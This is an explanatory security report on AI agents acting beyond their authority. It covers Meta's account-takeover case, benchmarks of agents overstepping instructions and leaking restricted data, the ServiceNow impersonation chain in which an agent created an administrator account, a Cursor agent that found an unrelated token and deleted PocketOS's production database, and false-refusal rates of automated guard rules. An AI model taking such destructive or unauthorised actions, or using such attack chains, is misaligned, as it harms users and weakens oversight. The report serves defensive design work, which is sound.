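Each request has to be limited by the rights of the person who made it. Reducing the deputy's own rights, the usual advice for agents, doesn't solve this problem, because any user may forget a password and the recovery system therefore needs the power to reset every account. Likewise, if the hypothetical retailer restricted its deployment agent to ten databases, a support engineer with no rights over any of them could still use the agent to change all ten.

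### Three ways to connect an assistant to a sensitive tool

*Meta AI Agent Account Takeover*, by AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, compares three designs. Its code is a simplified reconstruction, not Meta's. In the vulnerable version, the assistant replaces the email address on file without checking who owns the account, so an ordinary password reset then goes to the attacker.

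**The assistant only starts the account change.** It sends a verification message to the address already on file. The owner completes the change through that message, so the model never makes the change or handles a secret code. A stranger who asks about someone else's account gains no access.

The stranger can still make the system send the owner repeated genuine messages, then add a fake one that claims to come from support. AI Village recommends limiting how often anyone can start the process, merging repeated requests into one and not revealing whether an account exists. In its own sample, however, the assistant's reply confirms that the account exists by including a partly hidden version of the owner's address.

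**The tool verifies the account owner itself.** The assistant may call the tool, but the first call only creates a random code and sends it to the address on file. The tool makes the change only after a second call that includes the code. An attacker who completely misleads the model still can't use it to complete the change, because the model never sees the code.

This design has the same weakness to unwanted messages, and the sample code has another. It stores the requested new address with a confirmation code. When the confirmation code comes back, the tool checks that it is valid and was issued for a change of address, then saves whatever address the second call contains, even if the owner confirmed a different one. The message to the owner also contains only a link, not the new address. The tool should show the owner the exact change and then carry out the stored version, which would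 make the confirmation a bound approval.

**A policy layer sits in front of every tool.** The assistant sends each call to one program, which looks up the rule for that tool and decides whether to run it, ask for verification or refuse. AI Village prefers this design because developers don't have to remember to write the check in every tool. But a mistake in the central rules affects every tool they cover. If somebody marks a sensitive tool as safe to run automatically, the assistant can use it without verification.

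AI Village warns against sending a verification message before checking who owns the account, but its own sample does this. When a user asks to change an email address, the sample saves the pending change, emails that user a confirmation link and stops before it reaches the ownership check. The sample does not include the code that handles the confirmation. Unless that code checks ownership, a signed-in user could request a change to a stranger's account and confirm it from their own mailbox, because the confirmation would prove who they were but not that they had any right to the account.

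The hardest fault to notice occurs when the policy layer checks one parameter and the tool acts on another. Suppose a call contains both a user name and an account number. The policy layer confirms that the user name belongs to the person asking, but the tool ignores the name and changes the account with that number, which belongs to somebody else. Each program works as its developers intended. To prevent this, the policy layer can convert the user name to a single account number, check that the person asking owns that account, and pass only that number to the tool.

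The tool can also repeat the ownership check on the record it is about to change. This is worth doing even with a policy layer in place, because a script or an older interface may bypass that layer and call the tool directly.

### Whether a model can make the check itself

The Next Web argued that a human support agent would have verified the caller's identity. But Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that attackers also talk support staff into giving them access, and that chatbots are just as eager to help. A more careful model might refuse, and two sets of experiments help show whether a company could rely on that.

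In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents go beyond what their user has asked for. They collected 44 documented cases and developed them into 286 tasks in ten areas, from office work to healthcare. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing the task and which actions the user has not authorised. In one, the user asks for the cause of a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts the user's sensitive code there.

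The researchers deliberately left the unauthorised actions technically possible, so only the model's own judgement could prevent them. In 6,864 runs, they tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that runs a model and gives it tools).

The agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2 per cent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for the best combination of model, effort and harness to 26.6 per cent for the worst. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with a rate of 19.3 per cent at low effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary work pressure (23.5 per cent) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6 per cent). A defence that only detects attackers would therefore miss many of these failures.

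Agents that consulted the user before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, against 21.6 per cent for the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. This does not show that asking caused the better behaviour, because the agents chose when to ask, and the same caution, or something about the task, may explain both. The simulated user also answered every question and refused any unauthorised action that the agent proposed, whereas real users may be busy or may agree without reading.

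The true rate of overstepping may be higher, since the judges looked only for the actions on each task's list. But even an agent that never overstepped in this benchmark could have failed at Instagram. In the benchmark, the user is presumed to be entitled to give the instruction, and the agent is tested on whether it stays within it. Meta's assistant did what the person in the chat asked without checking that the person had authority over the account.

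Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, came closer to that problem. They simulated a small company in which an employee asks an assistant a harmless planning question. The assistant can read only the public staff directory, so it passes the question to a specialist agent in personnel, finance or security. The specialist can read the full record and replies through the assistant, but the employee is entitled to only the public parts.

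The specialist also had a tool for questioning the agent that had sent the request. If the specialist asked who the original requester was and what that person could see, the system would answer from the authenticated session. In 90 runs with ten models, no specialist asked this. Restricted information reached the employee in 70 runs, or 77.8 per cent. Every model leaked restricted information at least once, and four did so in all nine of their runs.

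In all 30 personnel runs, the models withheld salary details from the employee, but they disclosed performance ratings in 21. Perhaps they judged how sensitive each fact was in general, which doesn't determine whether this employee may see it.

Ma and colleagues had set up the system to be vulnerable. They designed it not to pass on the employee's identity, encouraged the agents to trust one another, and told the specialist to give complete answers. The description of the question tool didn't mention permissions either. The leak rate is therefore weak evidence of how often this happens in real companies. But the result shows that an agent may never check whom it is working for, even when it has a way to find out.

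Ma and colleagues then changed the system so that each request carried the employee's authenticated permissions. In 20 new runs, restricted information never reached the employee, and the system always produced an answer. They tested only one model, and by the method they use elsewhere for error ranges, zero leaks in 20 runs is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 16 per cent. Their measure of a useful answer was also loose, since any reply with one relevant keyword passed.

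They also built a stricter option, which puts the rule in the tool that reads the record. The tool refuses any request that arrives without a trusted identity, or in which the specialist names a different requester from the one the system has authenticated. The specialist may still be wrong about whom it is serving, but its mistake no longer determines what the employee can see.

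## ServiceNow: one forged identity that passed every control

Ma and colleagues' stricter tool refuses any request without an authenticated identity, so it works only if the system has authenticated the right person. In October 2025 Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the software-security company AppOmni, showed that ServiceNow could authenticate the wrong person from the first message. With no account or password, he impersonated an administrator through a chat channel and had an AI agent create a new administrator account for him.

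Large organisations run their internal requests and records on ServiceNow's platform. Staff use its chatbot, Virtual Agent, to order equipment, report faults or reset a password, often from Slack or Microsoft Teams and without logging in to ServiceNow. The chatbot originally followed only workflows that developers had written. ServiceNow later let it start AI agents, which plan their own steps and use tools to change records.

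Costello reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October. The company published it on 12 January 2026 as CVE-2025-12420 in the public catalogue of software flaws run by MITRE (2026). ServiceNow rates its severity there as 9.3 out of 10 and describes it as a way for an unauthenticated user to impersonate someone else and do whatever that person is allowed to do. Costello's attack was a demonstration, and ServiceNow said it knew of no real attacks.

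### A chat channel that took an email address as proof

When a program such as Slack passes a message to the chatbot, ServiceNow must identify both the program and the employee who wrote the message. It can identify the program by a fixed secret, which works like a password, and the employee by matching the sender's email address to an account. ServiceNow documents this automatic linking for messaging apps. Matching by email is a reasonable shortcut if the app has already signed the employee in and the secret proves that the message came from the app.

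The channels that ServiceNow added for AI agents met neither condition. According to AppOmni, they came with the same unchanging secret in every customer's copy of the platform, so the secret proved little about where a message came from. Linking then required an existing email address but no second factor. Anyone who had the secret could give an employee's email address, and ServiceNow would treat the rest of the conversation as that employee's.

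The customer's MFA may have been working correctly, but it protected the normal login, which this route bypassed. The route also bypassed single sign-on, which lets staff use one company login for many systems.

Costello rated the faulty linking on its own as a fairly small risk. An attacker could send messages in a colleague's name, perhaps to trick someone in the support team, but could not read the replies, which went to an address set in advance. The risk became critical because the same channel could also start agents. Costello found that a user with the right permissions could start any active agent this way, even one the company had never made available in a chat.

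### An administrator's rights, correctly applied

In ServiceNow, an access list determines who may start an agent, and a separate setting determines whose rights the agent uses while it runs. By default, the agent uses the rights of the person who started it, as ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explained six weeks before Costello's report. Like on-behalf-of access, this default prevents the confused deputy problem.

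In Costello's demonstration, the check worked as designed. ServiceNow had linked the conversation to an administrator, who is allowed to create accounts and assign roles, so the agent could do both.

The attacker could also choose whom to impersonate. The thief at the hypothetical retailer had only the support engineer's rights, but anyone who could forge an identity in ServiceNow could get an administrator's rights with just an administrator's email address. Limiting an agent to its user's rights gives little protection in that case.

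### A tool that could write to any table

The agent in the demonstration was an example that ServiceNow supplied with its AI application. Costello told TechInformed that all customers were at risk because they received the agent by default. One of the agent's tools could create a record in any table. ServiceNow stores user accounts in one table and their roles in another, so the tool could also create an account and make it an administrator.

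The tool needed a limit on which tables it could change. A format check would not have helped, because every value in these calls was valid. In an earlier article about ServiceNow, AppOmni described an agent of the same name that worked only on tables for tasks, such as support tickets. Costello does not explain the difference, but a limit like that would have stopped his later demonstration. ServiceNow classified the flaw as "execution with unnecessary privileges", which fits the agent's excessive powers better than the forged identity.

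### A confirmation that the requester could give

ServiceNow had set the tool to supervised mode, which means the agent must ask for confirmation before using it. The agent asked twice, before creating the account and before making it an administrator. Costello could not see either question because the agent's replies went elsewhere. But ServiceNow accepted answers through the channel he had used for the original request, so he was still able to approve both steps.

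The confirmation therefore showed only that the person who requested the change still wanted it. ServiceNow describes the supervised setting as a choice of whether "to ask the user for permission", so the same person requests and approves the change.

Asking the requester for approval helps when the requester is genuine. In the earlier article, Costello described planting instructions in a support ticket. When an administrator had an agent process that ticket, the agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into one that the attacker could read. In supervised mode, the real administrator would have had a chance to notice the odd extra step and refuse. Costello advised companies to use this mode for every powerful tool. Supervised mode does not stop an impostor, however, because the impostor answers in the administrator's place.

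Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, call this arrangement, where the agent shows the question and the answer arrives on a channel the agent can write to, in-channel confirmation. They argue that an approval is a second factor only if someone who has compromised the agent cannot produce it. Nobody had compromised the agent at ServiceNow, so an approval must also depend on something that an impostor in the chat does not have.

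### Why the controls amounted to one

ServiceNow's description of its access model shows how the error spread. When one component starts another, the platform checks access against the identity that the first component ran under, then applies the second component's own identity setting. With the default setting, each later component runs under the identity from the start of the conversation. None of the later checks verifies again who is in the chat.

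The access list let the agent start because the request appeared to come from an administrator. The agent then ran with that administrator's rights, which were the only limit on what its tool could write. The same supposed administrator gave the confirmation. In the earlier calculation for layered controls, every later control had a pass rate of 1 for anyone who got in as an administrator, so the whole chain's pass rate was that of the first control.

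Costello told TechInformed that conversation logs also don't show whether somebody spoofed the user who began the conversation. An investigator would see an administrator ask for a new account and then confirm the request. He suggested looking at evidence outside the conversation, such as a network address the administrator doesn't normally use, or a new account with an email address from outside the company.

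ServiceNow said it was "unaware of this issue being exploited in the wild" (quoted in Willing, 2026, *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents*). The US cyber security agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" in the MITRE entry on 14 January 2026, and AppOmni reports no victims. There is no good reason to think an attack took place, but one like this would have been easy to miss in the conversation logs.

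### One change at each step

Any one of four changes would have broken the demonstrated chain. Each leaves something for an attacker to do.

| Control | Change that would have broken the chain | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in checks | A second factor before the channel links a sender to an account | Impersonate users whose second factor they also control |
| User-context authorisation | A rule that this agent never inherits roles that can manage accounts | Use the other roles that the agent may inherit |
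| Parameter validation | A fixed list of tables for the tool, excluding accounts and roles | Create false records in the permitted tables |
| Human approval | Confirmation on a device that the real user registered earlier | Succeed if the real user approves without reading |

Only a second factor at account linking keeps the impostor out altogether. The other controls work because they don't depend on who the chat user appears to be.

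ServiceNow already had a way to make the second change. Role filtering, formerly called role masking, lets an agent's builder choose which of the user's roles the agent may inherit. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* explains that this is for cases in which highly privileged people start agents that should not have high privileges. The limit applies whether the user is a real administrator or an impostor. It does not help with an agent whose job is to manage accounts, because that agent needs the roles that the filter would remove.

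A company can also give the agent its own account with a few fixed rights, so that an attacker gains nothing extra by impersonating an administrator. But ServiceNow presents this option mainly as a way to give an agent more rights than its users have. Used that way, it would still block that attack but bring back the confused deputy problem, because users could have the agent do things they aren't allowed to do themselves.

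For the fourth change, *AI Identity* (2026) describes a suitable standard from the OpenID Foundation, which develops rules for digital sign-in. The steps are:

1. The agent sends its request for approval directly to the company's sign-in service.
2. The sign-in service sends a prompt to a device that the user registered beforehand.
3. The user approves or refuses on that device.
4. If the user approves, the service issues the agent a token for the action.

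An impostor in the chat could not answer a prompt on the administrator's phone, and the prompt would alert the administrator to the attack. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) adds that the agent can keep working while it waits for a reply, which is useful because agents often act long after the user has left the conversation.

The device alone doesn't make the approval safe. The *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, was written for operations such as bank transfers. It recommends different methods for signing in and for approving, so that a criminal cannot trick a user into approving a payment by asking them to log in again. It also advises new credentials for every operation. At ServiceNow, the same generic approval worked both for creating the new account and for giving it the administrator role. Under this rule, the approval could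 not have been reused for the second step.

OWASP also says that users should have to confirm a change of approval phone on their current phone. Without that rule, an attacker with administrator rights might first register their own phone, as Storm-0501 did with its own MFA method.

### ServiceNow's fix and Costello's advice

ServiceNow replaced the shared secret and removed the example agent. It updated the copies of the platform it hosts and gave patches to customers who run their own. AppOmni said cloud customers did not need to do anything, though ServiceNow also mentions updates for hosted customers with unique configurations in its catalogue entry.

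Customers heard about the flaw well before the public did. The Stack reports that ServiceNow kept its short notice in a customer portal, and that the public CVE entry appeared two days before Costello was due to publish. ServiceNow told him it had waited to give customers with their own servers time to install the patch.

Costello considers the fix too narrow. It closes the route he demonstrated, but a company may have built its own channel that links people by email address alone, or its own agent with similar powers. He told The Stack that customers depend on the supplier to repair flaws in its products, but nobody will repair the flaws in products that customers build themselves.

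His first recommendation is to require MFA whenever a channel links an outside sender to an account. This would have stopped the impersonation, and ServiceNow has a setting that lets customers require it for any channel. However, the script that does the linking must also issue the MFA challenge and check the answer, so an administrator could turn the setting on and still have no working control.

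The second is to review new agents before they go live. ServiceNow has a feature that can require a designated person to approve them. This would help with agents that employees build, but it would have caught this one only if the review also covered the supplier's example agents.

The third is to remove agents that nobody uses. This would have protected any customer who had switched off the example agent, since an attacker could start only active agents. ServiceNow flags agents that have gone unused for more than 90 days, so a company that waits for the flag would leave an unnecessary agent available for at least that long.

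Costello did not recommend changing where the confirmation goes. Requiring MFA when an account is linked makes that change less urgent, because the person in the chat is more likely to be the account's owner. But someone who takes over the conversation after the MFA check could still approve their own request.

He also warned against relying on single sign-on. It might stop the attacker from logging in to the new account, but by then the attacker can already give the agent orders as an administrator. They could tell it to allow direct logins again, or to open a way to the company's data that requires no login.

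AppOmni has a commercial interest in the subject. On 19 November 2025, after the fix but before the flaw became public, AppOmni (2025) announced a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents and blocks prompt injections. AppOmni found the flaw and also described it as the most severe AI-driven vulnerability so far. Willing notes that the attack did not need clever prompt injection, so blocking prompt injections, the product's main selling point, is not the remedy for this flaw. ServiceNow's entry confirms the impersonation and credits Costello with finding it, but the details of the agent's confirmation requests come from Costello's account.

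ServiceNow has since changed newly activated copies of its platform so that nobody can start an agent unless an access list explicitly allows it, but existing customers have to opt in to this rule. The rule would keep out an impostor posing as an employee without the required role, but not one posing as an authorised administrator. ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent*, updated in September 2026, says supervised mode provides human oversight of sensitive actions but does not specify who approves them or through which channel. A customer who relies on that mode should test whether the person who requests a change can also confirm it in the same chat.

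## Railway: a production database deleted by one valid request

On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. The agent sent one request, with a genuine access token, to Railway, which hosts PocketOS's servers and data, and Railway's system carried it out. Unlike the ServiceNow case, this one involved no impostor, and nobody had planted an instruction.

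### How a staging task reached the live data

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day. He was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The agent was working on a routine task in staging when a credential didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, where a database on Railway stores its data.

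The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent then sent the token and the volume's identifier directly to Railway's API. The volume held production data, and by Crane's count its deletion took nine seconds. The backups he could see in Railway disappeared too.

Crane had given the agent rules against destructive actions, but they were only text for the model to read, and no software enforced them. When he asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* objects that a model asked to explain itself produces plausible text from whatever is in the conversation, including the rules. That objection is sound, so the wrong guess is only a likely cause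 of the deletion. The evidence for the request is firmer, because Crane and Railway both published the same command.

Such accidents still happen with newer models. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one in July, and that backups saved only part of the data.

### Two stories about the backups

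Crane wrote his post before anyone had recovered the data. He said Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, so one deletion destroyed both, and that his newest usable copy was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from his customers, who had no record of who they were. He spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway engineer Abdelwahab gave the company's account a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable, but Railway had since recovered the database. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that the data came back "apparently in full".

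The two accounts partly describe different copies of the data. In December 2026 Railway's *Backups* page still warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and Railway tells database users that these backups do not protect against deleting the volume. Railway made the offsite copies for disasters such as hardware failure, and customers had no button to restore them.

Customers could not count on Railway to recover deleted data either. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer deleted the wrong production volume through the same API operation and asked whether Railway had its own copy (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Crane got a different answer, and the attention to his post, which had more than 6.8 million views by the end of April, may have helped.

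According to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, says his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Crane agrees about the 30 minutes, but they came at the end of an outage that lasted about two days. He had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion and received a reply, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

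### Who was at fault

Crane blamed Cursor because its advertised safeguards had not stopped the agent, but he blamed Railway more for accepting a deletion without confirmation. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reports that he later admitted one mistake, "having a production key on our computer".

Cooper described the cause as a "rogue customer AI" that held a token with full permissions and called a legacy endpoint, an old route into the system. But ten days before the incident, Railway's customer guide *Manage Volumes with the Public API* still included that operation, with a note that deletion was permanent. Abdelwahab conceded more, writing that Railway's token creation process had not made the right choice obvious and that the API lacked a protection its dashboard had.

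The Daily WTF also faults PocketOS for leaving a key in a file and relying on its host for backups. O'Reilly's *When an Agent Deletes the Production Database* argues that the AI mainly amplified ordinary weaknesses, because a person making the same mistakes would have worked more slowly and might have noticed halfway through. The customer of 13 April, who does not mention an agent, shows that people can make nearly the same mistake.

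Any of the three companies could have prevented the deletion, but Railway was best placed to do so because every deletion has to pass through its system, whichever agent or script sends the request and however carelessly the customer stores keys.

### What the token could reach

Token scope is a limit that the host sets when it issues a token, and it determines what anyone holding the token can request. Railway had four levels of scope at the time of the incident, and its *Public API* page listed the same four in December 2026. The broadest is the account token, the kind the agent found.

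| Token | What it reaches | Could it delete PocketOS's live volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything the user can reach, in every workspace | Yes |
| Workspace | Everything in one team's workspace | Yes, if production is in that workspace |
| Project | One environment of one project | Only if Railway issued it for production |
| OAuth, for apps that act for a user | The workspaces or projects the user selects | Depends on the permissions the user grants |

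Crane was right that Railway's account, workspace and project tokens can't be limited to one kind of operation. The Daily WTF's author created a project token to check and found no way to restrict what it could do inside its environment. But Crane went too far in writing that every Railway token gives full control, because Railway would have rejected the deletion if the agent had used a project token for staging. PocketOS needed its token for domain changes, presumably on its live services, so even the narrowest token suited to that job could have deleted the production volume.

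Customers also had practical reasons to choose a broad token. In jjao's Railway forum thread *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, a customer learns from a reply that the resources in question need an account token. Railway now tells agents to choose the narrowest token sufficient for the task.

Expiry also limits what an agent can do, because an expired token no longer works, whatever access it once gave. Railway's OAuth access tokens last an hour, but the token on the PocketOS computer was long-lived. Railway cancelled its customers' older API and project tokens in October 2026, but only after an unrelated breach (Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*).

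Neither limit helps if the agent can look for a token that permits more. The O'Reilly piece reports that the same thing recently happened to a client, and suggests running agents in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can see only some of the computer's files, although this also limits what they can do.

### A check of format and a check of meaning

The only value that mattered in the agent's request was the volume's identifier. Railway's API checks the format of such values and returns an error if the format is invalid. This identifier was genuine, so it passed the check.

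The deletion request named only the volume and didn't mention production. A Railway project has separate environments, such as staging and production, and a volume can have an instance with its own data in each. A thread on Railway's forum, *environmentId required input for volumeCreate but failing silently*, indicates that one volume could have instances in every environment, so a single identifier might cover both the test data and the live data. The agent raised this possibility in its explanation, but neither Crane nor Railway says whether it happened here.

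A check of meaning looks up what the identifier refers to and compares the answer with the task's limits, which a person must record where the agent can't edit them. The rule can be short:

```
task.environment = "staging"        (a person sets this beforehand)

when the agent asks to delete volume V:
    if V is not a well-formed identifier, refuse
    instances = the host's own records of every instance of V
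    if the lookup fails or finds nothing, refuse
    for each instance:
        if instance.environment is not task.environment, refuse
    delete V
```

In the PocketOS case, the identifier would pass the first line of the rule. The lookup would then find an instance in production. Because the task's environment is staging, the code would reject the request before any data was deleted, whatever the agent believed about the volume.

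Like the user's identity in the Instagram case, the environment has to come from trusted records and not from the model, which would probably have written "staging" by mistake. The rule also requires the environment to match the task, instead of refusing anything labelled "production", because a live environment might be called "main" or "eu-west". The lookup and the deletion should happen as one operation, so that nobody can connect the volume to a live service in between.

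Deciding which system should run the rule is harder. The software around the agent can have a record of the task, but the agent at PocketOS bypassed any such software by sending its own command with a token it had found. Railway receives every request, but it has information only about the token, not about what somebody asked the agent to do. A company can solve this by giving a staging task a staging token, so that Railway's own scope check applies the rule. If the task needs production access, the company can keep the token in a gateway, a separate program that applies the rule and forwards only the requests that pass, so the agent never holds the token.

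Crane's main demand is that Railway require a confirmation no agent can give by itself. The O'Reilly article and The Daily WTF both doubt this demand, because companies use APIs for automation and a script can't stop to answer a question. A rule that compares two records also avoids this objection, because it doesn't need anyone to answer.

### Lists, limits, previews and narrower tools

Comparing environments would not have caught the customer's mistake on 13 April. Two volumes were attached to the same database, and the customer meant to delete the spare one but chose the one with the data. If the task was to repair production, a request to delete either volume would have passed the check.

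An **allowlist**, a list of the objects the agent may touch, would have blocked the deletion if it had contained only the spare volume. It also makes the code refuse any new volume until a person adds it, whereas a list of forbidden volumes leaves a new production volume unprotected until somebody lists it. An allowlist needs upkeep, and a team that tires of refusals may allow everything.

A limit on the number of requests stops an agent that repeats a mistake, but it doesn't prevent a single large one. Railway lets customers on its Pro plan send up to 10,000 API requests an hour, and one request deleted PocketOS's database. For deletions, a limit on size works better. If an agent may delete only volumes that are nearly empty, it can still clear up spare storage but can't remove a database with years of bookings.

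A **preview** shows the result of a change before it happens. Railway's dashboard has one, called staged changes, which collects changes and shows the differences before the user deploys them. For PocketOS, a useful preview would have shown that the request would remove a production volume and its backups, which a reader could not tell from the identifier. Code can also check a preview and refuse the change if it would affect anything outside the task, and a person may have to approve it too. Either way, the preview must be compulsory on every route, including the API, where the request bypassed Railway's preview.

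The last measure is to give the agent **narrow operations** instead of a command line where it can write any request. A tool called "replace the staging password" can't delete a volume, because its code contains no deletion. But a predefined tool can still be destructive. Glama's *volume_delete* page describes a tool for Railway, made outside the company, that deletes any volume given only its identifier, and an agent could use it to repeat the PocketOS deletion. For such a tool to be safe, the environment must be set in its code, and the agent must have no access to a broader token. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own server for agents, which offers a fixed set of tools, but the claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

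### The 48-hour delay

Validation prevents a bad request from running, whereas delayed deletion lets users undo it afterwards. In August 2025, Railway began giving users who deleted a volume in the dashboard 48 hours to restore it. Railway's *Changelog #0252* (2025) explained that deletion had previously been final, and that users sometimes moved too fast or selected the wrong environment.

Railway's dashboard gave deletions a grace period, but the API operation that the agent called had none, according to a reply in sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* Abdelwahab describes the API's older arrangement as a contract in which a program signs in and names an operation, and the operation runs. Automated release systems had come to rely on that. This explains why Railway might hesitate to change the operation, but a delay before the data disappears would rarely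 break a script that only needs to delete a volume, so the omission looks more like an oversight than a choice.

After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API (Railway's *Changelog #0288*) and also delayed the removal of backups. If these changes had been in place in April, PocketOS would still have gone offline, but Crane could have restored the volume himself within minutes.

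The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. A deletion on a Friday afternoon, like this one, becomes permanent on Sunday afternoon, before an office closed for the weekend reopens. Railway does email a restoration link for deletions made in the dashboard.

The delay also applies only when a volume is deleted. A reply in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) indicates that a customer who wipes a volume instead of deleting it cannot get the data back this way. In another thread, *Volume data loss*, the tables inside a healthy volume had emptied, and Railway's automated reply said it had no snapshots to restore them from. An agent that empties a table can do as much harm as one that deletes the volume, and to recover the data a company needs copies that the agent's token can't reach.

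### How well automatic rules perform

A check that compares two environment names is easy to code, but most instructions are harder to turn into rules. In *FAVA*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which a language model drafts the rules.

The model reads the task and writes rules for it, covering what the user wants, which data need protection and the order in which steps must happen. Ordinary code turns these rules into a graph of how information passes between tools. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, then tests each proposed action against a general policy written by people, which might forbid sending secret data to the network. The system blocks any action that breaks the policy or whose risk remains unclear.

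The researchers ran this on 801 cases from existing benchmarks. The right answer was to block 638 of them and allow 163. They ran other approaches on the same cases, among them AgentSpec, a 2025 system that applies rules at run time. Adding up their results for the four sets of cases gives these totals:

| Check | Forbidden cases blocked (of 638) | Legitimate cases blocked (of 163) | What decides |
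|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | 236 (37%) | 43 (26%) | A model that reads a written policy |
| AuthGraph, rebuilt | 256 (40%) | 6 (4%) | A comparison of the agent's actions with the user's intent |
| AgentSpec | 290 (45%) | 40 (25%) | Rules applied as the agent runs |
| Word patterns | 488 (76%) | 100 (61%) | A fixed list of suspicious text |
| SafeAgent, rebuilt | 542 (85%) | 47 (29%) | A risk check on data, wording and destination |
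| FAVA | 631 (99%) | 69 (42%) | A solver, using rules that a model drafted |

The comparison favours the researchers' own system. They had no public code for AuthGraph or SafeAgent and rebuilt both as best they could, so the originals may do better. Still, no system in the table blocked nearly all the forbidden cases without also blocking many legitimate ones.

FAVA decided 90.5 per cent of cases correctly, but this score obscures how often it blocked legitimate cases, because four cases in five deserved blocking. On OpenAgentSafety, the largest of the four sets, it scored 84.4 per cent, the same as a program that blocks everything. On OctoBench, it scored 90.8 per cent, while blocking everything would have scored 92.6. Across these two sets, where FAVA had to work from instructions in ordinary prose, it blocked 69 of the 72 legitimate cases.

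Forbidden actions are much rarer in real work than in a benchmark. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, 100 of which are forbidden. At its overall rates, FAVA would block 99 of the forbidden actions and about 4,190 legitimate ones. With about 42 wrong refusals for every right one, a team would soon switch the check off.

FAVA did much better on the other two sets, deciding all 225 cases correctly, including 91 legitimate ones. But the researchers point out that in 190 of the 225 cases, the benchmark itself supplied the evidence about what had gone wrong. The result shows that the solver applies a rule correctly once it has the facts, but it doesn't show that the system can find them. When the researchers removed the labels, such as those marking secret data, FAVA did no better on any set than no check at all.

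This is encouraging for a case like PocketOS. The host already records which environment a volume belongs to, so no model has to infer it from text. People can write the rule once, as Mellafe Zuvic did for payments. For rare, dangerous operations, rules drafted by a model may be worth the refusals they cause, but the evidence does not support applying them to every agent action.

FAVA is fast enough for practical use, taking about 19 seconds to prepare its rules for a task and then typically under a thousandth of a second per check.

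Developers are already writing such rules, mostly for the model to read. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues examined instruction files for coding agents in public software projects active in 2026. In 90 per cent of the projects the files set an order of steps, such as running the tests before saving a change, and more than 40 per cent had nested conditions. Crane's rules for his agent were also text for the model to read.

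Turning them into code would not have been enough if the agent could still bypass that code. FAVA's guarantee holds only if every action with an effect passes through its gateway. FAVA also treats a terminal command as a single action and does not trace everything the command does. The PocketOS deletion was one such command, and it contained a working token.

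## AWS Cost Explorer: a production change without a second reviewer

Cost Explorer is the service that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, use to see what they are spending. In mid-December 2025, it went down in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. An engineer had been using Kiro, a coding agent that AWS also sells to its customers. As at PocketOS, nobody had broken in and the credentials were genuine. Unlike the agent there, Kiro didn't have to search for a token, because it already had the engineer's permissions.

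### What the newspaper reported and what Amazon accepts

According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, which published the story in February 2026, that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment here is the set of servers, data stores and settings on which a service runs. Rebuilding one is a normal way to clear a fault in a test copy, but in production customers have no service until the rebuild is finished. The newspaper reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

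Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also said that no customer had contacted it about the interruption and that services such as computing and storage kept running.

An Amazon spokesperson confirmed to Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh of Reuters that the interruption happened. Amazon also accepts that an AI tool was involved, though it calls this a coincidence. It agrees that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that it afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production.

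Amazon and the newspaper disagree about the length of the outage, which Amazon calls brief without giving a figure, and about a second outage. The newspaper's sources said the second one involved Amazon Q Developer, another AI coding tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon, so both sides accept that it happened but disagree about where.

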